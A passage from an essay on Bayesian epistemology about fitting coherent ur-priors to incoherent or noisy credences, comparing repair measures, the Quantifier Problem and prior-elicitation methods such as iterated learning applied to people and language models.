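misfit(up) = sum over E of weight(E) × D(f_E, up(· | E)),

and the closest rational fit is the permitted function with the smallest misfit. If some permitted function fits every response exactly, its misfit is zero for any sensible D and any positive weights. So for Ruth, whose odds of 2:1, 2:1 and 4:1 do fit together, every version of the method gives (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) if the observer requires only coherence.

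### Repairing the brother's odds

The brother's odds multiply to 4 around the loop instead of 1, so any repair has to remove a factor of 4 (about 1.39 in log-odds) from one or more of his responses.

Least squares in log-odds minimizes the sum of the squared changes. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so the method divides the correction equally, changing each response by a factor of about 1.59. His odds become 1.26:1 for the hall over the car, 1.26:1 for the car over the office, and 1.59:1 for the hall over the office. His ur-prior is then about (0.41, 0.33, 0.26).

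The observer could instead minimize the sum of the absolute changes. The total is then 1.39 however the correction is divided, provided that no response moves in the wrong direction. Many ur-priors therefore tie, including all of these:

| Ur-prior (hall, car, office) | Hall over car | Car over office | Hall over office | Where the brother went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1)/7 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 | Only on learning "not in the car" |
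| (2, 1, 2)/5 | 2:1 | 1:2 | 1:1 | Only on learning "not in the hall" |
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 1:2 | 2:1 | 1:1 | Only on learning "not in the office" |
| (1, 1, 1)/3 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 | On learning "not in the office" or "not in the hall" |
| (0.41, 0.33, 0.26) | 1.26:1 | 1.26:1 | 1.59:1 | A little on all three |

These accounts of the same man are quite different. In the first, he has the same ur-prior as Ruth and would respond badly to one piece of news. In the fourth, he has no initial preference among the three places and overreacts to two pieces of news. Least squares selects the last row because that row is a compromise, although nothing in his responses shows that he errs a little everywhere.

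Every tied ur-prior makes the hall at least as likely as the office, although the brother treats the two as equally likely when he compares them directly.

More questions could show which response is the odd one out. Suppose the umbrella might also be in a café, and that when the brother's evidence leaves only two places open, he gives 4:1 for the hall over the café, 2:1 for the car over the café and 1:1 for the office over the café. Five of his six comparisons now fit weights of 4 for the hall, 2 for the car, and 1 each for the office and the café. Only the hall against the office does not fit. Minimizing absolute changes gives only those weights, because fitting the odd response more closely would mean changing at least two of the others. Least squares still gives a compromise of 2:1 for the hall over the office. Minimizing absolute changes therefore suits an agent who makes occasional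 large mistakes, while least squares suits one whose responses are all slightly off.

### Choosing a distance

Philosophers have mostly studied closeness of fit for credences held at one time. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) discusses an influenza expert who has a credence of 0.5 that the next pandemic will occur in a certain year and 0.1 that it won't. These credences should add up to 1, and he considers repairing them by "minimal mutilation", which means moving to the closest coherent credences.

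If the observer measures closeness by the sum of squared differences between credences, the repair adds the same amount to each and gives 0.7 and 0.3. The main alternative is Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. For two coherent functions f and p it is

KL(f, p) = sum over possibilities w of f(w) × log(f(w)/p(w)).

A generalized version also covers incoherent credences like Amira's. It multiplies both credences by the same factor, which gives 0.83 and 0.17. The two repairs give different estimates of Amira's confidence from the same credences.

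The order of f and p matters in general, though not for Amira. If the agent's credences come first, the penalty is heavy when the candidate gives little probability to something the agent considers likely. If the candidate comes first, the penalty is heavy when it gives substantial probability to something the agent considers almost impossible.

The choice of measure makes little difference for the brother. Squared differences in credence, least squares in log-odds and both directions of Kullback-Leibler divergence all give (0.41, 0.33, 0.26) to two decimal places. His credences are all moderate, and the measures nearly agree in that range.

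They disagree about agents who are nearly certain of something. Suppose a neighbour gives even odds on the hall against the car and on the car against the office, but 99:1 for the hall over the office. With equal weights, the four measures give these results:

| Measure to minimize | Repaired odds, hall over office | Ur-prior (hall, car, office) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change in log-odds | 21:1 | (0.79, 0.17, 0.04) |
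| Kullback-Leibler, candidate first | 9:1 | (0.70, 0.23, 0.07) |
| Kullback-Leibler, agent first | 4.4:1 | (0.59, 0.28, 0.13) |
| Squared change in credence | 3.6:1 | (0.55, 0.29, 0.15) |

The last measure lowers the neighbour's credence from 0.99 to 0.78. This is a change of only 0.21 in credence but 3.3 in log-odds, which least squares in log-odds would penalise heavily. The observer therefore has to decide whether the difference is large. If the neighbour's 99:1 is a careful judgement, the first row is the most faithful to it. If he says "99 per cent" whenever he feels fairly sure, the last row is probably better.

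A credence of 0 has infinite log-odds, so the observer must replace it with a small number before using least squares in log-odds. Under Kullback-Leibler divergence with the candidate as the first argument, the ur-prior must also give 0, since any other value has an infinite penalty. The other two measures allow the ur-prior to give some probability to a possibility the agent has dismissed.

### How much each response should count

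The fits so far give each response equal weight. If the observer gives the brother's response to "not in the car" ten times the weight of each of the others, least squares in log-odds gives (0.34, 0.33, 0.32), which is nearly even. If each of the other two gets ten times the weight of that one, the result is (0.53, 0.30, 0.17), which is close to Ruth's ur-prior. The weights matter more here than the choice among the four measures.

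One might weight each response by how likely the agent is to receive that evidence. But that probability should come from the agent's ur-prior, which the observer doesn't yet have. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, use a measure that takes it from the candidate. If the agent's credence in A given E is q, the candidate pr departs from it by

|pr(A and E) − q × pr(E)| = pr(E) × |pr(A | E) − q|.

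Each error counts in proportion to the probability that the candidate gives to the evidence.

This measure breaks the tie in the brother's case. Under (4, 2, 1)/7, his response to "not in the car" is wrong by 0.3, and that evidence has probability 5/7, so the misfit is 0.21. The misfit is 0.25 under (1, 2, 1)/4 and 0.20 under (2, 1, 2)/5, which is the smallest possible. By this measure, his mistake is therefore in how he compares the car with the office.

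De Bona and Staffel have a practical reason for this measure. The smallest misfit equals the most that a bookmaker could be certain of winning from the agent if no bet has a stake above £1, including bets that are called off if E is false. If the brother bets according to his three responses, a bookmaker can be sure of winning 20p. The smallest misfit is a good measure of how much his incoherence could cost him, but it is a less convincing way to find out what he believes, because a candidate can have a smaller misfit by giving a low probability to the evidence on which it matches his responses badly.

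Statisticians face the same choice of weights when they have several conditional distributions that no single joint distribution can satisfy. According to *An alternative approach for compatibility of two discrete conditional distributions* (2017), Barry Arnold and Dattaprabhakar Gokhale proposed a method in 1998 for finding what they called the "least discrepant" joint distribution. The method minimizes Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the given distributions as the first argument.

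Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, applied this method to BERT, a masked language model, which fills in a missing word using the words on both sides of it. If a sentence has two gaps, BERT gives probabilities for the word in either gap, conditional on each word that might fill the other. The word in one gap thus serves as evidence about the word in the other, and a joint distribution over pairs of words would correspond to an ur-prior.

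An agent's behaviour may not exactly fit any coherent set of prior beliefs. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains this by counting. With two gaps and a vocabulary of two words, there are four possible pairs, whose probabilities sum to one, so three numbers determine the joint distribution. A masked model supplies four numbers, a probability for each gap given each possible word in the other, and these can conflict. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word, so its probabilities for pairs can't conflict.

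Torroba Hennigen and Kim gave every possible neighbouring word equal weight. On adjacent gaps in sentences from a standard collection called SNLI, the average divergence between the smaller of two BERT models' probabilities and those of the closest joint distribution was only 0.018. When the neighbouring word was the one actually in the sentence, the average divergence was 0.181, ten times as large. Most of the roughly 28,000 words in BERT's vocabulary would be bizarre in any given gap, so equal weighting produces a joint distribution that fits BERT more closely in contexts that almost never occur than in those that do.

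The repaired probabilities were sometimes better than BERT's own at predicting the missing words. In the SNLI test they reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 13.78 to 13.26, but on a collection of news summaries they increased it from 4.91 to 5.27. The improvement suggests that making a model coherent can make it more accurate about language, but it doesn't show that the repaired probabilities accurately describe the original model. An observer who wants to know what an agent believes shouldn't prefer a repair because it is more accurate about the world.

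*Optimal compromise between incompatible conditional probability distributions* (2017) combines each set of conditional probabilities with a distribution over the contexts to form a complete joint distribution. If no choice of context distributions makes the joint distributions agree, it looks for a compromise. For the brother, this would mean deciding how likely each piece of news is before comparing his responses, which would make the weights explicit.

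### Which functions to permit

These examples all permitted every coherent function, but a loaded account may require more than coherence. If it includes the Principal Principle, the gambler's 0.25 becomes 0.5, provided that his knowledge of the coin's chance is part of his evidence and so must stay fixed.

Other norms apply to the credences an agent would have after receiving evidence. Lin (2025) argues in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* that such norms can be as fundamental as conditionalization, and that together with it they restrict which priors are rational. One of them, Open-Mindedness, which comes from the philosopher Abner Shimony, requires that for each hypothesis under serious consideration, some possible evidence would raise its probability above 1/2.

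Both raven-watchers violate Open-Mindedness if there are infinitely many ravens. The one who treats each raven as a separate coin toss gives a probability of 1/2^n to the next n ravens all being black. The one who learns from experience initially gives it 1/(n + 1). Both values approach 0 as n grows, so both agents give probability 0 to "all ravens are black", and conditionalizing can never raise it. Subjective Bayesians, who require only coherence, would accept both ur-priors, but Open-Mindedness requires changing them.

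Any positive probability for "all ravens are black", however small, satisfies the norm, because enough black ravens will raise it above 1/2. But the smaller the probability the observer adds, the closer the result is to the agent's original responses. For any finite list of responses, the observer can therefore make the misfit as small as they like without reaching a minimum, so there is no closest permitted function. Requiring a probability of at least one in a thousand, say, would give a closest fit, but the observer could not derive that figure from the raven-watchers' responses.

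### Ties and the Quantifier Problem

Ties cause a different difficulty for the loaded rule, which Meacham calls the Quantifier Problem. Suppose the brother accepts that he should follow a closest rational fit, and (4, 2, 1)/7, (2, 1, 2)/5 and (1, 2, 1)/4 are all equally close. Three requirements then seem reasonable:

- He should follow the same fit at all times. It would be odd to give the hall a credence of 4/5 on Monday after learning that the umbrella isn't in the car, and 1/2 on Tuesday with the same evidence.
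- If he makes a mistake, the rule should still tell him what to believe afterwards.
- The rule shouldn't favour one of the tied fits over the others, since nothing about him makes it closer.

No rule can meet all three. To see why, compare three ways of stating it, which differ only in the order of "there is a closest fit", "at every time" and "ought":

| Version of the rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
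| At every time, it ought to be that there is a closest fit that he follows then | He may switch between fits as often as he likes |
| It ought to be that there is a closest fit that he follows at every time | After one mistake he can never satisfy the rule |
| There is a closest fit such that, at every time, he ought to follow it | One of the tied fits is binding, for no apparent reason |

The brother can recover from a mistake only if he has a separate obligation at each time. If each obligation leaves the choice of fit open, he can choose a different fit each time. Preventing that requires settling the choice before any of the obligations apply, which privileges one fit. The only way to leave the choice open and still hold him to what he chooses is to impose one obligation that covers his whole life, and a single mistake violates that obligation permanently.

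Meacham is inclined to give up either the first requirement or the third, and leaves the choice between them open. Giving up the first seems better for the brother. Switching between fits is a strange habit, but he would still have defensible credences at each moment. Giving up the third requires a fact about which of the tied fits is binding, and Meacham finds it hard to see what could break the tie.

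Ties also occur outside the umbrella example. De Bona and Staffel describe an agent, Jane, with credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to either of them, or dividing it between them, gives coherent credences that are equally close to Jane's on De Bona and Staffel's measure. Her credence in A after learning B could then be anything from 4/9 to 5/9.

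Some philosophers avoid ties by holding that each body of evidence permits only one rational state of belief. The third version of the rule is then harmless, because no other permitted function can tie for closest fit. But Meacham points out that these philosophers still need to specify the fit. Saying that the closest fit is the one rational function, without saying which function that is, only asserts that a closest fit exists, and people who reject the view could assert that too.

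A less drastic remedy is a measure that doesn't produce ties. Least squares in log-odds gives exactly one answer whenever the agent's comparisons connect all the possibilities and the observer requires only coherence. But ties can return if the permitted functions are few and far apart. If rationality allowed only the two raven-watchers' ur-priors, an agent exactly halfway between them would have two closest fits. And where least squares gives a single answer, the observer's choice of measure has replaced the choice that the third version left unexplained.

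An observer who only wants to describe the brother can report a range instead of choosing among the tied fits. The ur-priors that tie on absolute changes put his probability for the hall between 1/4 and 4/7.

### Whether the fit reflects the observer

A critic might say that the closest rational fit reveals more about the observer than about the agent. The observer decides what counts as rational, how to measure distance and which responses matter most. Depending on these choices, the observer could attribute to the brother anything from a strong leaning towards the hall to none. The objection looks even stronger in the gambler's case. His credences are already coherent, so the change from 0.25 to 0.5 comes entirely from a norm he may never have accepted.

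The critic is right about the gambler, which is a reason to require only coherence at first and to measure the distance to any stricter standard separately. The objection is then much weaker, because the choice of measure makes no difference for agents like Ruth, whose responses already fit together, and little difference for agents whose responses nearly fit. If the brother's odds had multiplied to 1.1 instead of 4, any repair that moved his responses only in the needed direction would have changed each of them by at most 10 per cent. The observer's choices therefore matter most when the agent is badly incoherent. The misfit shows how incoherent the agent is, so reporting it along with the ur-prior helps readers judge how far to trust the ur-prior.

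The choice of measure is not always arbitrary either. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that with suitable pairs of measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent are guaranteed to make an agent's credences more accurate. The Brier score, for example, measures accuracy by adding up squared errors, so lower scores are better. Amira's original credences score 0.26 if the pandemic comes that year and 1.06 if it doesn't. The repair to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers both scores by 0.08, to 0.18 and 0.98. The repair to 0.83 and 0.17 scores 0.06 and 1.39, so it makes her less accurate if the pandemic doesn't come. Someone who measures accuracy by the Brier score therefore has a reason to prefer the first repair.

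The choice of measure is also connected to how credences are combined. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi considered how to turn the incoherent estimates of a panel of experts into one coherent set that best represents the panel. One can repair each expert's credences and then average them, or average first and repair afterwards. In a blog post, *A little more on aggregating incoherent credences* (2017), Pettigrew called this a dilemma because there seemed to be no principled reason to prefer either order.

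The dilemma disappears if the measure matches the kind of average. Amira's colleague Benito has credences of 0.2 and 0.6 in the same two propositions. If we average his credences with hers first, we get 0.35 and 0.35, and repairing these with either measure gives 0.5 and 0.5. If we repair each person's credences first and then average, squared differences again give 0.5 and 0.5, but generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence gives 0.54 and 0.46. Pettigrew proves that, within a large family of measures, only squared differences make the order irrelevant for ordinary averages. For geometric averages, which multiply credences and take roots, only generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence does. So an observer with a reason to average several records of an agent in one of these ways also has a reason to use the matching measure.

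These arguments limit the observer's freedom, but they concern which repair would be good for Amira or convenient for whoever combines her opinions with Benito's, not which repair describes her best. Where no argument settles the choice, the observer can report a range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) do something similar in *Measures of incoherence*. They measure incoherence by the rate at which an agent is certain to lose money. This rate depends on what the loss is divided by, so they consider several divisors to find a plausible range.

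The best reply to the critic is that the choice of measure can express a testable hypothesis about the agent. De Bona and Staffel recommend conservative repairs for agents who don't know where their incoherence comes from. An agent who discovers the source of the error, they say, should correct it, even if the result is further from her original credences. Likewise, an observer who learns that the brother misheard "car" as "cat" should ignore his response to that piece of news. The other two responses give (4, 2, 1)/7 without any repair.

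An observer who doesn't know the source of the brother's errors can still compare the measures, because each implies something about how he tends to err. The observer can set aside some of the brother's responses, fit an ur-prior to the rest with each measure, and see which measure's ur-prior best predicts the responses set aside. This needs more than the brother's three responses, since any two of them fit some ur-prior exactly. Asking the same question more than once also helps, because the brother might give 1:1 today and 3:1 tomorrow on the same evidence.

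## Estimating a prior from noisy answers

If Ruth's brother gives odds of 1:1 for the hall over the office today and 3:1 tomorrow on the same evidence, no ur-prior can match both answers. Some of the difference is noise, and an observer needs a model of how he arrives at an answer to allow for it. His ur-prior and the likelihoods he gives to the evidence determine his posterior, which is his credences after he takes the evidence into account. A response rule then determines how he answers given that posterior. For example, he might always name the place he thinks most likely, or he might name each place with probability equal to his credence in it.

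To estimate the ur-prior, the observer has to know or assume the likelihoods and the response rule. A wrong assumption about either can produce a very precise but incorrect estimate.

### Fitting a prior to predictions

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, to make predictions about everyday quantities. Each student made one prediction about each of five quantities, such as the total time on hold to a box office given a wait of three minutes so far, a man's life span given his present age, or a film's total takings given its takings so far.

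Write t for the amount so far and T for the total. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that you are equally likely to come across the man, the film or the phone call at any point, so the likelihood of t is 1/T for any total of at least t. The posterior is then

p(T | t) ∝ p(T) × 1/T, for T of at least t,

and the predicted total is its median, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Different priors lead to different patterns of prediction:

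| Prior for the total | Example | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Life spans, with mean 75 and standard deviation 16 | Near the mean for the young, a little above their present age for the old |
| Power law, T^(−γ) | Film takings | t × 2^(1/γ) |
| Erlang distribution, T × e^(−T/β) | Pharaohs' reigns | t + 0.69β |

The best prediction of a film's total takings is about one and a half times what it has earned so far, so the prediction for a film that has earned $40 million is about $60 million. The same rule works badly for life spans, because it predicts that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old will live to 112.

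The students' median predictions for life spans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives were indistinguishable from the best predictions based on the real distributions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took those distributions from public records and adjusted nothing to fit the students' answers. Predictions for cake baking times were also close, although baking times follow no simple curve. The researchers had to drop the questions about marriages because 52 per cent of the answers were "forever".

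Researchers disagree about how real waiting times are distributed, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred the prior for time on hold from people's answers. They fitted a bell curve, a power law and an Erlang distribution to the median answers, and a power law with γ = 2.43 had the smallest squared error. This prior implies that people expect the whole wait to be about 1.33 times the wait so far, so after three minutes on hold they expect a total wait of about four minutes.

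Whether 2.43 describes the students' prior depends on the other two parts of the model. Suppose callers think they are more likely to face such a question late in a wait than early, so that the likelihood of t is 2t/T² instead of 1/T. Or suppose they report the mean of their posterior instead of the median. Different priors then lead to exactly the same predictions:

| Likelihood of t | Answer reported | γ | Waits over 10 minutes, if the shortest is 1 minute |
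|---|---|---|---|
| 1/T | Median | 2.43 | 1 in 27 |
| 2t/T² | Median | 1.43 | More than 1 in 3 |
| 1/T | Mean | 4.03 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Asking about more waits would not distinguish these rows, because all three predict 1.33 times the wait so far, however long it has been. A uniform likelihood and the median are both reasonable assumptions for a phone call, but the estimate depends heavily on them.

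### Whether the prior belongs to anyone

Each student answered only one question about each quantity, so the medians combine answers from many people. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, suggested that the pattern might come from averaging the answers of people who each know very little. In their model, MinK, a person remembers only k examples of a quantity. If asked to what age a 50-year-old man will live, someone who remembers men dying at 40, 80 and 84 ignores the 40 and answers 80, the smaller of the other two. If every remembered example is too small, the person adds a fixed percentage to the present amount.

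With k as small as two, MinK reproduced the students' median answers even more precisely than the Bayesian model did. People who can each recall only two deaths have no detailed prior over life spans, but their combined answers would look as if they came from one. If MinK is right, the observer has recovered an ur-prior that describes the crowd as a whole but no individual in it.

Many answers from each person should resolve this question, but MinK is hard to fit to one person's answers because the observer doesn't know which examples that person remembers. Someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 will make very different predictions from someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, avoided this problem by using each person's answers to generate that person's later questions.

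### Turning each answer into the next question

This procedure is called iterated learning. Suppose an observer shows Ruth photographs of her street on various July days and asks whether it was raining in each. Her prior for rain in July is 0.2, and as before she thinks the street is nine times as likely to look rainy in rain as in dry weather. Her posterior for rain is 0.69 if the street looks rainy and 0.03 if it looks dry. Suppose also that she answers by sampling from her posterior, so she says "rain" for 69 per cent of the rainy-looking photographs.

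The observer then treats her answer as if it were true and picks a photograph to match. After "rain", the next photograph looks rainy with probability 0.9, and after "dry", with probability 0.1. This gives the following probabilities:

| Ruth's last answer | Next photograph looks rainy | Her next answer is "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.09 |

If the chain starts from "rain", the probability that she says "rain" falls to 0.63, then 0.43, then 0.32, and reaches 0.20 by the tenth round. If it starts from "dry", the probability rises to 0.20. The observer can therefore estimate her prior by counting how often she says "rain" in later rounds.

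To see why the chain settles there, suppose one of her answers is a random draw from her prior. The observer uses her likelihoods to choose a photograph, so the answer and the photograph together have the probabilities she would expect for the weather and the view. Her next answer is a draw from her posterior given that photograph. Averaged over the photographs, her posteriors equal her prior, so this answer is also a draw from her prior, and so are all later ones. Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that, under mild conditions, such a chain reaches the prior from any starting point.

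The proof requires the observer to know Ruth's likelihoods. If the observer used probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to choose the photographs, while Ruth still reasoned with 0.9 and 0.1, the chain would settle at 0.31. The proof also requires Ruth to treat each photograph as a fresh question and to sample her answers.

Lewandowsky and colleagues ran eight chains of 20 questions with each of 35 people in Australia and Louisiana, and mixed the chains at random. If someone predicted that a man would live to 80, the next question about life spans was about a man of a random age up to 80. MinK implies that once a person answers with the smallest example they remember, they will give the same answer to every later question in that chain, because each one starts from a lower value.

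The answers stopped depending on the starting values within one to four questions. Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed the last ten answers in each of six chains, leaving out marriages and waiting times. On average, people still predicted higher totals when the question mentioned a higher present amount. The slope was 0.86 for film takings and only 0.13 for running times, but a Bayesian with a bell-curve prior would also give nearly the same answer to most questions about running times.

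The distribution of everyone's answers was closer to the Bayesian model's predictions than to MinK's for four of the six quantities, but MinK with two examples was slightly closer for poem lengths and life spans. The strongest evidence against MinK is therefore that individuals kept varying their answers in a sensible way. This is evidence against any model in which a person relies on the same few examples every time, but not against one in which people retrieve a few new examples from a large store for each question. Lewandowsky and colleagues say their experiment could not distinguish this last model from a full Bayesian calculation.

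They also concede that an observer cannot use people's judgements alone to separate the prior from the response process. In this case they had the real distribution of each quantity, and the chains ended near it. That would be a strange coincidence if people were using a different prior and a different response rule. An observer who wants to recover an unknown prior has no such distribution to compare with.

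### Iterated learning with language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths tried the method on a version of GPT-4. They ran 100 chains of 12 questions for each topic at a temperature of 1. In one chain, the model predicted that a man of 20 would live to 65. A random draw between 1 and 65 gave 51, and the model predicted that a man of 51 would live to 78.

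For everyday quantities, the chains' final distributions peaked in about the same places as those of Lewandowsky's participants but were often narrower. GPT-4 was more accurate than people about the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths also asked about events with no known distribution. To estimate when superhuman AI would arrive, they gave the model a year in which human-level AI had been achieved, asked for the year of superhuman AI, and drew the next question's year uniformly at random from the range below the answer. The median settled at 2042. That median depends on the uniform likelihood, which is purely an assumption here because there is no sampling process like meeting a man at a random age.

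The result for coins was odder. GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The observer then used the predicted proportion of heads as the coin's bias and simulated ten new tosses for the next prediction. The chains ended with most coins landing nearly always heads or nearly always tails, and human chains behave similarly. It is unclear whether GPT-4 expects most coins to be that unfair.

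Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose a model has no prior about coins and simply scales up what it sees, so that seven heads in ten tosses always become 70 in 100. The observer then simulates ten tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.7, which might give eight heads, or five. As this repeats, the number of heads drifts at random until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays because the simulated coin now has a bias of 0 or 1. The drift favours neither direction, so a chain that starts at seven heads ends at ten 70 per cent of the time and at zero 30 per cent of the time. An observer who believed the model was sampling from a posterior would infer a prior that favours unfair coins, which Cui and Yu call a false prior.

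Cui and Yu propose running the chains from different starting points. If the model samples from its posterior, the starting point stops mattering, but if it scales up what it sees, its results depend on where the chain started. They tried this on six models, most of them from 2024, again at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting point almost exactly as the scaling rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled on roughly fair coins from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on coins that mostly landed tails. None of these three produced the two extremes. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths had used, so that model's U-shaped distribution could reflect either its prior or the scaling rule.

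GPT-4o's results show a weakness in the test. Its chains always ended at all heads, wherever they began, which counts as sampling by the test's criterion. But Cui and Yu think GPT-4o was mostly scaling up what it saw while avoiding predictions of no heads, which left all heads as the only trap.

An agent can also pass the test by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose Ruth says "rain" to every rainy-looking photograph and "dry" to every other one. Her chain stops depending on its starting point and settles at a probability of 0.5 for rain, although her prior is 0.2. Any prior between 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same result, so we can learn almost nothing about her prior from the chain.

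The same doubt applies to the questions about life spans, where all six models' answers stopped depending on the starting value and Cui and Yu concluded that the models were sampling. The same would happen with a model that had the right prior but always reported the median of its posterior, because most ages lead to nearly the same prediction. About two thirds of its answers would fall between 71 and 74, and an observer would infer a prior far narrower than the true one, which has a standard deviation of 16. This might explain why GPT-4's distributions are narrow. Asking the same question many times, without building a chain, would be a simple further test, because the answers of a model that samples from its posterior should vary as widely as the posterior does.

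### Subtracting the evidence

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid sampling and read the probabilities of a language model's possible answers directly. They treat the task as a Bayesian inverse problem, which means inferring an unknown quantity from noisy measurements of its effects. For question i, their model is

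y_i = u + δ_i + noise,

where y_i is the observed log-odds of an answer, u is the log-odds in the prior, and δ_i is the shift that the evidence in question i produces. All the questions share one prior. With more than two possible answers, there is an equation like this for each answer compared with a fixed reference answer.

The observer also needs a starting opinion about u. Cheng and colleagues use a bell curve around zero, which amounts to a mild expectation that the model favours no answer over any other. They find the best estimate by gradual numerical adjustment, but in this simple model one can also write it down:

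estimate of u = m / (m + τσ²) × average of (y_i − δ_i).

Here m is the number of questions, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ increases with how strongly the observer expects u to be near zero. The observer subtracts the evidence from each answer, averages the results, and shrinks the average towards zero. Apart from the shrinkage, this is the least-squares fit in log-odds that could make an incoherent agent's responses coherent.

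Ruth's July prior shows how it works. Suppose she gives four somewhat erratic answers:

| What Ruth has seen | Her credence in rain | Log-odds | Evidence | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| A rainy-looking street | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.20 | −1.79 |
| A dry-looking street | 0.02 | −3.89 | −2.20 | −1.69 |
| Another rainy-looking street | 0.75 | 1.10 | 2.20 | −1.10 |

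The remainders average −1.42. If the noise has variance 0.1 and τ is 1, shrinkage changes this to −1.39, which is a credence of 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.25. If the observer thought her answers were much noisier, with a variance of 4, shrinkage would move the average halfway to zero, giving a credence of 0.33. Averaging her log-odds without subtracting the evidence would have given 0.29.

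Cheng and colleagues tried the method on three small models: Gemma 3 (1 billion and 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). In the first experiment, they told each model that a string of letters had been encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and asked for the size of the shift. The 200 strings they used were random letters, so no answer from 0 to 25 was better than any other, and they set the evidence term to zero. A model with a uniform prior would have given each answer a probability of about 0.04.

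All three models had clear preferences. Both Gemma models favoured small shifts, and the larger model strongly favoured one particular shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Llama spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

The second experiment used BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues used only questions that don't contain enough information to answer, on six topics: age, disability, gender identity, race and ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation. They classified the three options in each question as fitting the stereotype, going against it, or "unknown", which is the correct answer. Then they estimated a separate prior for each model and topic.

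BBQ's usual score is a single number that is positive if a model favours stereotyped answers. The larger Gemma model had similar positive scores for disability and religion, but its estimated priors were quite different. On disability, it rarely answered "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both of the other options. On religion, it mostly answered "unknown", and the rest of its probability leaned towards the stereotype. To take invented figures, probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the stereotyped, opposite and unknown answers give stereotyped answers a lead of 0.10, and so do probabilities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The smaller Gemma model often divided its probability fairly evenly between the two unsupported answers, which produces a score near zero even though the model was guessing.

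This distinction is useful, but it doesn't depend on the Bayesian model. Cheng and colleagues treated the evidence as constant in both experiments, so there was nothing to subtract and the estimated prior is a slightly shrunken average of the model's answers. Tabulating the average probability of each option would have shown much the same thing.

They take their narrow intervals as a sign that the data identify the priors well, but a narrow interval shows only that the average is precise, not that the questions share one prior. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.88 on half of 800 questions and 0.12 on the other half. The method returns a prior of 0.5 with an interval from about 0.47 to 0.53, even though none of the model's credences is near 0.5.

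Cheng and colleagues describe the prior as a surrogate, a compact summary of a language model's preferences rather than an object stored inside the model, and they do not assume that language models carry out Bayesian inference. On that reading, their prior is close to an ur-prior on the functional account.

### Telling belief from evidence and habit

Subtracting the evidence works only if the observer knows how strong the evidence is. For any number c,

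u + δ_i = (u + c) + (δ_i − c),

so an observer can add c to the prior, take it away from every evidence term, and predict exactly the same answers. Collecting more answers doesn't help. If the evidence terms are completely free, the observer can even set the prior to zero and attribute everything to the questions.

The cipher experiment may contain such a constant. Every question mentions a Caesar cipher, and the phrase is evidence for a shift of 3 because that is the best-known version. Like November for Ruth, the phrase never changes, so the estimate might describe what the model expects when told that someone used a Caesar cipher, rather than what it expects of ciphers in general.

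To determine the constant, the observer needs at least one question where they know how strong the evidence is, or a pair where the evidence is equally strong in opposite directions. For example, Ruth's log-odds might be 0.81 after a rainy view and −3.58 after a dry one. If the observer assumes only that the two views are equally informative in opposite directions, they can infer that her prior log-odds are halfway between, at −1.39, and that each view shifts them by about 2.2.

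Habits of answering cause a similar problem. Suppose Ruth tends to say yes, and this doubles her odds for whatever the observer asks about. Asked whether it is raining, she gives odds of 1:2, and the observer underestimates how dry she expects July to be. But if the observer also asks whether it is dry, the habit works in the other direction. Her odds for dry weather are 8:1, when 2:1 would match her first answer. In log-odds, half the difference between her answers about rain and about dry weather is her belief, and half their sum is her habit:

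belief = (−0.69 − 2.08) / 2 = −1.39

habit = (−0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 0.69.

So her credence in rain is 0.20, and the apparent incoherence between p and not-p comes from a bias towards "yes". This assumes the bias is equally strong for both questions. An observer can similarly deal with a preference for the first option in a list by asking again with the options reordered.

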